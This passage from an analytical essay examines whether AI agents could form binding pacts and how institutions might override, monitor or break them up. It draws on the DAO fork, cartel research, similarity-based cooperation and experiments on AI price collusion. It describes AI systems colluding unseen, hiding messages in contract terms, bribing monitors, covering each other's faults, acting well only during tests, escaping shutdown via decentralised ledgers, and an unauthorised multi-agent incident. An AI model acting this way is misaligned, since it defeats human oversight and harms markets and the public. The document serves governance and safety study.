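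An override can also weaken threats more than promises. Schelling points out that once a threat has failed to deter, both sides have reason to undo it, because carrying it out would hurt them both and achieve nothing. The victim of a broken promise, by contrast, wants the institution to enforce the penalty. An institution could therefore agree to cancel any commitment if everyone affected asks it to. The exchange of spare parts would stay binding because a cheated firm would refuse to ask, but the target of a threat could expect the threatener to join in asking for cancellation.

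This rule wouldn't stop every threat. Someone who makes many demands may refuse to cancel a threat because carrying it out would teach others a lesson, so the institution would still have to reject some commitments at the start. The rule would also weaken useful threats, such as a promise to retaliate against an invader.

### How people reversed an automatic contract

The DAO's investors got their money back in 2016 through an unplanned override. Buterin (2016) explained the theft in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* on the day it was discovered. The attacker called the function that splits money off from the fund, then called it again from inside the first call, repeatedly collecting ether, Ethereum's currency. The money went into a second fund, from which the attacker could not immediately withdraw it.

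Fortune (2016) published part of a letter, supposedly from the attacker, whose writer claimed 3.6 million ether as a rightful reward because the code allowed the transaction. The writer had a point if the code was the whole agreement, but most investors had presumably not agreed that it was.

Ethereum's programmers first prepared a change that would freeze the money. On 28 June, Lange (2016) warned in *Security Alert* that a security flaw in the change could let an attacker keep legitimate transactions off the ledger. The alternative was a "hard fork", a new version of the ledger that would move the money to a recovery contract.

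Wilcke wrote in *To fork or not to fork* (2016) that neither the Ethereum Foundation nor any other single body could decide whether to fork. A hurried online vote would determine the default setting in Geth, one of the main programs for running Ethereum. The fork took place on 20 July, 33 days after the first notice of the theft. Buterin reported in *Hard Fork Completed* (2016) that it moved about 12 million ether and that roughly 85% of miners, whose computers maintained the ledger, had adopted it. A minority kept running the old ledger, which survives as Ethereum Classic.

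This override was hard to abuse because so many people had to accept it. But it had no written grounds, no judge and no procedure for hearing the attacker's side. The Foundation also had more influence than Wilcke's description suggests. It published the software and chose the vote that set the default. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin (2016) also announced that the Foundation would use its resources to support the new ledger.

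People continued to use Ethereum for contracts, so one reversal did not destroy its credibility. How much the reversal reduced trust is hard to tell, because the theft had already damaged trust and leaving the thief with the money would have damaged it too. The rescue also depended on luck, because if the attacker had been able to withdraw and sell the ether within an hour, moving it back a month later would have taken it from whoever had bought it.

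### When the institution is the danger

An override under human control could still serve only the few people who hold it, since they can use it against rivals or sell it to them. A government with the only key to a contract registry could cancel its critics' agreements but not its supporters'. A company that ran the registry could approve contracts between its own agents and reject its competitors' contracts.

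Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) explains how advanced AI could make this kind of capture easier. Even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, some of whom may refuse an order. If AI systems loyal to one leader replaced them, that check would disappear. The head of an AI company could also have its AI workforce build hidden loyalties into the next generation of systems, which other institutions might then use.

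Forethought is concerned with people seizing state power using AI that surpasses top human experts. A contract registry might be vulnerable before AI reaches that level, because fifty clerks are much easier to replace than an army. The replacements would only need to be willing to approve what the director wants.

Some of Forethought's remedies would also suit a registry, including audits for secret loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and several independent suppliers for critical government systems. A leader trying to take control could remove some of these protections. Those that no single person can switch off, such as outside oversight, are the most likely to last.

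### Control in name only

An institution can also lose control without anyone seizing it. An official who has approved 5,000 harmless contracts may stop reading them. The institution could test for this by planting contracts it knows to be harmful. A careful reviewer who catches 80% of these would miss five in a row about once in 3,000 tries, so five misses would be strong evidence that the official is signing without reading.

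Reliance on AI is harder to notice. Contracts between AI agents may be too long or technical for an official to check alone, so the official asks an AI assistant. Suppose three officials must approve each contract, and each would miss one harmful contract in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only 0.1% of harmful contracts get past all three. If all three follow the same assistant, and it misses one in ten, 10% get past, so three approvals protect no better than one.

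In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) raises this concern about AI reviewers of scientific papers, which may appear independent but share a model and its systematic errors. Törnberg suggests using reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and having each record a judgement before seeing the others'. The same precautions would help officials who use AI assistants.

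Different models can still share a weakness, since developers train them on similar data. They could also collude, especially if the contract under review would benefit AI systems generally. Officials therefore need some checks that don't depend on an assistant's opinion. Standard templates help because people can study them without time pressure. Machine-checked proofs like those the Airlock requires also help. Both limit the contracts that agents can make, and neither can show whether a clause is fair to outsiders.

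An institution could directly test human control by occasionally reversing the assistant's recommendation in a trial case and seeing whether the official notices. If officials follow reversed advice as readily as the assistant's actual advice, the assistant is making the decisions.

### Sharing the override

Splitting an override among several key holders protects against capture but makes the override harder to use in an emergency. The table assumes five holders, each with a 10% chance of being under a wrongdoer's control and, in a real emergency, a 20% chance of being unavailable or refusing to sign.

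| Signatures needed | Chance that a wrongdoer controls enough keys | Chance that a justified override fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 8% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 6% |
| 4 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

Three signatures look like a reasonable compromise, but an institution could set different thresholds for different acts. Two key holders could pause a payment for 48 hours, for example, but cancelling it would take four. A wrongdoer with two keys could then delay contracts but not void them. In an emergency, two holders could usually pause the payment and then have two days to collect the other two signatures. Even a pause would do harm, though, if the goods spoil or a truce depends on prompt action.

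The calculation treats the holders as independent. Five officials who answer to the same minister would act more like one holder than five. Courts, a regulator, a consumer organisation and a foreign institution would make a better group, though they would disagree more often.

Narrow grounds for override protect honest parties better than a general promise of restraint. If an institution cancels 20% of penalties unpredictably, every contract has a *q* of 0.8. If it cancels penalties only in contracts that rest on forged evidence, exceed an agent's mandate or harm an outsider in a listed way, *q* stays close to 1 for all other contracts, so they bind almost as strongly as they would without an override.

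Schelling recommends tying a threat to visible acts rather than intentions, even if the dividing line is somewhat arbitrary, and the same approach would suit the grounds for an override. A contract that sends money to a safety monitor is easy to identify, whereas almost any contract could be called "against the public interest". However, AI systems can design a harmful pact that falls just outside a clear rule. For such cases, an institution could keep a broader power that requires more signatures to use, and compensate any honest party that loses money. In the spare-parts game, a firm that has sent its parts and received nothing would need a payment of 3 to be as well off as if the deal had gone through.

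### Logs, appeals and separate duties

Parties can estimate *q* only if they can find out how the institution has behaved. A public log of its overrides, with reasons, would show them. If 1% of its decisions were abuses, and outsiders could recognise an abuse from the log, the chance of finding none in 300 decisions would be only about 5%. A clean record is therefore fairly good evidence about ordinary cases, but much weaker evidence about a crisis.

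The log is one of several safeguards that follow from Törnberg's proposals. Törnberg sets out seven principles for institutions that govern AI agents, four of which bear directly on an override:

- **Accountable and contestable authority:** The institution records its decisions and reasons, and an independent body hears appeals.
- **Separate functions:** Different bodies do jobs that call for different standards. For example, the regulator that approved a contract would not judge a complaint about that approval.
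- **Independent judgement:** Reviewers do not all rely on one model or see each other's answers first.
- **Human direction:** People set the purposes and acceptable risks, and answer to those affected. Agents have freedom within those limits.

Törnberg acknowledges that these safeguards can go wrong. Promotion based on past performance can concentrate power in an established group, and appeals can repeat the original bias if the appeal body isn't really independent. Openness can also help agents coordinate without permission. A contract log might help them do so if they hid messages in the terms. The public version could therefore give only the type of contract, the decision and the reason, and only courts could see the full text.

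The principles come mostly from research on human institutions, and Törnberg presents them as hypotheses to test on AI agents. MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI research agents that Törnberg designed and runs, puts five of them into practice. It has a public event log and a machine-readable constitution, and holds identifiable operators responsible for their agents. It doesn't enforce contracts, so it can't show how much the power to override a contract reduces its credibility. An experiment could measure that by giving matched groups of agents the same contracts and varying only who may cancel them and on what grounds.

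### Who has this role in law?

No law or accord in force in December 2026 appears to give a public body the job of approving, monitoring and overriding binding agreements between AI agents. Courts come closest, but they have no ongoing access to the agents' records and no technical means of stopping a smart contract.

Governments have gone a little further on automatic threats. In November 2024 the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement did not provide for inspectors or a shared override, so each country still has to trust the other to comply.

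## Could AI systems keep pacts without a device that people hold?

An institution that runs a commitment device can refuse to enforce a pact between AI systems, but the refusal matters only if the systems need its help. The systems might keep the pact without it because each gains by doing so, or they might use a device that no person operates.

### Pacts that need no enforcement

A promise can hold without a court if the parties expect to deal with each other again. Suppose two firms play the spare-parts game repeatedly, and after each round there is a chance *δ* of another. Each firm sends its parts until the other fails to, and then never sends again. If both keep sending, each gets 2 a round, for an expected total of 2/(1 − *δ*). A firm that cheats gets 3 once and nothing afterwards, so sending is better whenever *δ* is above 1/3.

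A temporary punishment can be enough to deter cheating. *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (Harrington, 2018) describes two sellers who both charge high prices and go back to low ones for a while if either undercuts the other. In one example, each earns 3 a round at high prices and 2 at low prices, and a seller that undercuts earns 4. Undercutting gains 1 immediately and loses 1 in every round of punishment, so two rounds are enough to deter a seller that cares nearly as much about later profits as about present ones.

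Pacts are harder to keep in larger groups. Suppose *n* sellers share a profit equally, and any one of them could take all of it for a single round before the pact collapses. Under the condition in *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006), keeping the pact pays only if *δ*, the value a seller places on next round's profit relative to this round's, is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This threshold is 50% for two sellers and 90% for ten.

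Repetition also protects small deals better than large ones. If *δ* is 80% in the spare-parts game, future trade is worth 8 to each firm, which outweighs the 1 a firm gains by cheating on an ordinary order. But if a firm could get 20 by cheating on one unusual order, it would get only 10 by staying honest.

Reputation can support promises between agents that have never met, if each can look up how the other has behaved. AI agents may find it hard to rely on reputation because developers can easily copy, modify or restart them. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) raises this as a problem for people who want to punish agents, but it is also a problem for agents that want to trust each other. An agent that cheats can return under a new name, so a short record without cheating is weak evidence that an agent will keep its promises.

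AI systems that share a goal may not need promises. About 1,200 OpenAI agents coordinated without authorisation in the July 2026 incident, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Duclaux and colleagues observe that some did so even when it looked irrational for the individual agent. Shared goals could explain this, but so could the agents' similarity to one another.

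### Cooperation between similar agents

*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2023) studies agents that can't read each other's code. Each agent sees only one number, a noisy measure of how much its policy differs from the other's. Each agent's principal chooses a threshold in advance, and the agent cooperates if the number is no higher than the threshold.

Their main example has the same incentives as the spare-parts game. Each agent sees a number equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus a random amount between 0 and 1. If both firms choose a threshold of 1, there is no gap, so the number never exceeds 1 and both firms always send their parts.

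Suppose the first firm cheats a little by choosing 0.9. The gap is 0.1, so its own agent sends 80% of the time and the second firm's agent sends 90%. The first firm gets 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9 on average, which is less than the 2 it got before, because its partner cooperates less when the two are less similar. This deters cheating as long as receiving the parts is worth at least twice what it costs to send them.

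Two agents that see only a single number for how similar they are can sustain the same agreements as agents that can read each other's code, provided the number uses a suitable measure of similarity. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that, with a more natural measure and in a class of symmetric games, the best stable outcome gives both players the same payoff. Similar agents may therefore have less to bargain over than dissimilar ones.

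Neural networks did not easily learn this kind of cooperation. The researchers trained pairs of networks on a more complex version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, with each network in turn learning its best response to the other. All 26 pairs that started from scratch ended at or close to mutual defection. The researchers also trained other networks to do well against both exact copies of themselves and random opponents before pairing them in the same way. Of these 28 pairs, 26 reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff across all 28 was a little over halfway from mutual defection to full cooperation.

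The agents have to learn how similar they are. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a mediator could tell them, in which case people could control the mediator. But agents might also discover on their own that they come from the same code base, and it would be hard to keep two copies of a popular model from finding out that they are copies. An agent could also exploit another by exaggerating how similar they are.

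### Prices that rise without an agreement

AI agents can also keep prices high without exchanging messages. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements*, Riemer and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a small reasoning model set prices for competing sellers across 300 rounds. Each agent could see both sellers' past prices and its own sales and profits. The researchers started prices near the competitive level and repeated the experiment 20 times.

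Each unit cost $1 to make. With perfect competition the price would have been $1.47, and two sellers acting as a monopoly would have charged $1.93. The agents averaged $1.67, about 13% above the competitive price. In the table, profit gain is 0 at the competitive profit and 1 at the monopoly profit.

| What the researchers did | Average price | Profit gain |
|---|---|---|
| Told the agents to maximise profit | $1.67 | 0.44 |
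| Also told them that someone would monitor their behaviour | $1.62 | 0.28 |
| Also told them to avoid collusion | $1.90 | 0.19 |
| Had another copy of the model fine them | $1.64 | 0.39 |
| Steered them towards competition | $1.49 | 0.01 |
| Steered them towards collusion | $1.77 | 0.78 |

The instruction to avoid collusion made buyers pay more and sellers earn less than they did under the basic instruction. Riemer and colleagues think it made this small model less rational. Similar instructions worked better on GPT-5.4, so the failure may be weak evidence about stronger models. The fines also had much less effect than those in the Cournot market experiment, where a program applied fixed rules to public data.

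In the steering tests, the researchers changed the model's internal activity as it reasoned, which moved prices from almost fully competitive to strongly collusive. The written reasoning showed no sign of the change. The main AI judge put the probability of collusion at 32% to 34% throughout, and none of the seven judges tracked the shift. An institution that reads agents' reasoning for evidence of a pact could therefore miss one.

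High profits do not prove a pact either. Harrington defines collusion as a scheme in which sellers reward each other for high prices and punish each other for low ones. Two agents that both overprice by mistake would also score above 0 on profit gain, and this model sometimes lost money by pricing above the monopoly level. A better test would be to force one agent to cut its price and see whether the other retaliates and later returns to the high price.

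Even if the agents were colluding, they would have no contract that a court could refuse to enforce. Harrington argues that when managers independently adopt pricing programs that learn to collude, they have not made an agreement under American antitrust law.

### Devices that nobody operates

AI systems that do need enforcement could turn to a public ledger. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) made an early case for decentralized devices in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, arguing that whoever runs a central device may cheat its users. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If the top two bids are 100 and 60, the winner should pay 60, but an auctioneer who can see the bids could add a fake bid of 99 and collect 39 more.

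A mediator between AI agents could cheat in similar ways. It might see an agent's order and trade ahead of it, or take a bribe to misreport which program an agent is running. Sun and colleagues proposed replacing trust in the mediator with cryptography and smart contracts.

The authors worked for organisations such as the Ethereum Foundation and had a professional interest in this technology. Their own examples also suggest that decentralisation doesn't remove the problem, since the operators who order transactions on public ledgers can see them in advance and profit by inserting their own. Still, people who run a human-held device should take the argument seriously, because honest users will have a reason to leave if the operator cheats them. A ledger full of ordinary business would also make harmful pacts harder to spot.

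Marino and Juels (2026), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, warn of three dangers:

- **Autonomy:** There may be no bank or government that can freeze an agent's money, reverse its payments or delete its contracts.
- **Anonymity:** Investigators may be unable to trace an account to a particular agent, or to tell whether a person or an AI system controls it.
- **Automaticity:** A smart contract pays whoever meets its conditions, so an agent can recruit helpers who have no reason to trust it.

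Automatic execution matters most for making pacts binding, because it lets strangers rely on a pact without trusting each other. AI agents already hold cryptocurrency. One agent, called Terminal of Truths, received a wallet containing a novelty coin and promoted the coin online, and its holdings rose above $1 million. Developers can also run agents on decentralised networks of enclaves, where it may be impossible to shut down the agents or their contracts.

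Marino and Juels propose testing agents before giving them access to cryptocurrency, limiting what they can spend, and requiring several signatures for a payment. They also suggest building kill switches into the contracts that agents create, and monitoring for unusual activity. Many of these safeguards have to be in place before an agent gets access. Some of the required signatures could come from trusted AI agents, but those signatures would offer little protection if the agents were in the pact.

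People also keep some control over how funds on the ledger are used. Exchanges can check who is converting cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the companies that issue major stablecoins (digital coins tied to a currency such as the dollar) can freeze funds. Marino and Juels suggest that these companies demand evidence of human approval for suspicious payments. But agents could use poorly regulated exchanges, or spend their coins directly on computing power.

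People can also withhold the outside evidence that a smart contract needs. If a company keeps its inspection records private, it is harder for an agent to use such a contract to pay its monitor for hiding a fault, though the monitor could still leak the records.

### Cartels without courts

Price-fixing cartels are a useful historical test because they form even though their members usually can't sue each other for breaking the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow's survey finds that cartels last about five years on average, but many collapse within a year, others last between five and ten years, and some survive for decades.

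The pattern in Brazil is similar. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covers all 120 cartels that the country's competition authority sanctioned up to 2022. They lasted four years on average. About a fifth ended within three months, and the longest ran for around twenty years.

These figures come mostly from cartels that authorities caught. Undiscovered cartels may have lasted longer, and agreements that failed in the first meeting probably left no record.

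Germany has had both legal and illegal cartels, which allows a comparison. Before the Second World War, German courts enforced price-fixing contracts, and the country had an estimated 2,000 to 4,000 cartels at the end of the 1920s. A 1958 law banned cartels in general but let firms apply for exemptions. *Legal and Illegal Cartels in Germany between 1958 and 2004* (Haucap, Heimeshoff and Schultz, 2010) compares 864 authorised cartels with 95 illegal ones that the federal authority detected. The legal cartels lasted 13.4 years on average and tended to last longer and have more members than the illegal ones.

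Court enforcement may explain part of this difference, but the comparison can't isolate its effect. Legal cartels could also meet openly without fearing a raid. About half were agreements to specialise or cooperate rather than to fix prices, and the law allowed such agreements partly to help smaller firms compete.

The reasons cartels fail suggest that a cartel does not need courts once it is running. Levenstein and Suslow find that cheating sometimes breaks up cartels, but new competitors and disputes over how to adapt the agreement do so more often. Successful cartels build substitutes for a court by selling through a joint agency, reporting their sales to each other or to a third party, and paying compensation when one member sells too much.

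In a later study, *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011), Levenstein and Suslow found that international cartels with a plan for handling changes in demand were much less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to break up, as were cartels after 1995, when authorities began to pursue them harder. This suggests that people have to look for pacts and break them up, as well as refuse to enforce them.

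### What carries over to AI systems

AI systems could have several advantages over human cartels. They can watch each other constantly and respond within seconds, so a cheater would gain less before the others punished it. Two firms that change prices weekly have 52 chances a year to respond to each other, while two agents that change prices every minute have that many in under an hour. Settling on the same terms has been a major difficulty for human cartels, and copies of one model may find it easier.

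But people have more power over AI systems than over company managers. They can erase an agent's memory, replace it with a new version or stop it from meeting the same partner again, all of which make future dealings less valuable. They can also run an agent thousands of times in a simulated market to see how it responds to a price cut, which no authority can do with a manager.

The cartel evidence is least informative about a pact to seize control from people. A cartel member that breaks an agreement still faces the same rivals the next month, but an AI system that wins control over its partners may never need them again. In that case, the threat of losing their cooperation would not make it share what it won.

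### Which pacts depend most on a device

Refusing to enforce pacts between AI systems would do most to stop one-off, high-stakes deals between strangers, because neither side can punish the other later or rely on a track record or shared design.

| Possible pact | What could hold it together without a device | Likely effect of denying one |
|---|---|---|
| Two unrelated agents exchange stolen secrets once | Very little, unless they can swap them simultaneously | Large |
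| Several different systems plan to seize control and divide the gains | Reading each other's code or goals, if they can | Large while they remain opaque to each other |
| An agent bribes its regular monitor | Future favours | Moderate, and smaller the longer they work together |
| Two sellers keep prices high | Daily observation and the threat of a price war | Small |
| Copies of one model hide each other's faults | Similarity or shared goals | Very small |

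The size of the effect also depends on whether people can keep AI systems from using ledgers that nobody operates. If they can't, two systems that had never dealt with each other could make even a one-off deal binding by putting deposits in a smart contract, as long as the contract could check what each had done.

### Breaking up the pacts that remain

Leniency programmes are meant to make the members of a pact distrust each other by letting only the first to confess escape punishment. MAN was the first to confess to a European cartel of truck manufacturers and avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion. In 2016, the European Commission fined other members of the cartel a total of €2.93 billion.

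Idowu and colleagues propose a similar rule for AI agents. Suppose a pact is worth 10 to each of two agents if both stay silent. If only one reports it, that agent gets 0 and the other loses 30. If both report, each has an even chance of being first, so each loses 15 on average. An agent that thinks the other will report with probability *p* expects 10 − 40*p* from silence and −15*p* from reporting, so it should report if *p* is above 0.4. If people also give a reward worth 12 to whoever reports first, reporting is better whatever the other agent does.

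The same offer could fail with copies of one model. If each copy expects the other to choose as it does, it compares getting 10 if both stay silent with an average of −9 if both try to report first. The reward for reporting first would have to exceed 50 to make reporting the better choice. Leniency should therefore work better between different models, provided they care about the penalties and rewards.

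Evidence from people is mixed. In a laboratory experiment, Andres found that a leniency rule did not affect whether participants formed cartels, although earlier experiments had found an effect.

Whistleblowers are another source of reports. American financial regulators have received more good tips by paying informants a share of the fines. Idowu and colleagues suggest adding AI agents whose only job is to report collusion. As with rewards for monitors, people would have to check the evidence before rewarding a report.

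Market design makes pacts harder to form or maintain, so it doesn't depend on a confession. Idowu and colleagues give three examples from human markets:

- **Sealed bids:** In an open auction, cartel members can see a rival break ranks and immediately outbid it. With sealed bids, the defector can win before anyone notices.
- **Less public information:** The European Commission had container shipping companies stop announcing future price increases that did not bind them, because rivals could use the announcements to coordinate.
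- **New competitors:** Three French mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered the market in 2012. They then launched low-cost brands of their own.

A marketplace for AI agents could keep bids secret, delay publishing prices, admit agents built on different models and assign partners at random. In the spare-parts game, repeated dealings support cooperation only if the chance of meeting again is above 1/3, so a marketplace that kept that chance at 10% would remove that support.

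Regulators could also test agents before letting them set prices. Harrington proposes banning pricing programs with certain collusive properties and checking for those properties by examining the code or feeding it data. Riemer and colleagues would certify agents by their behaviour, using a wide range of opponents and secret tests that change often. Any change to the agent's prompt or training would void the certificate. An agent might still detect the test and compete only during it, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions during inspections.

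Each of these measures can also hinder useful cooperation. Idowu and colleagues call this the boundary problem and warn that harsh penalties could make agents avoid legitimate joint work. Assigning partners at random has a similar drawback, because it also keeps an honest buyer and supplier from building trust over many orders. They would then need escrow or an enforceable contract for deals that once relied on trust, so the marketplace would have to make those devices cheap enough for small orders.
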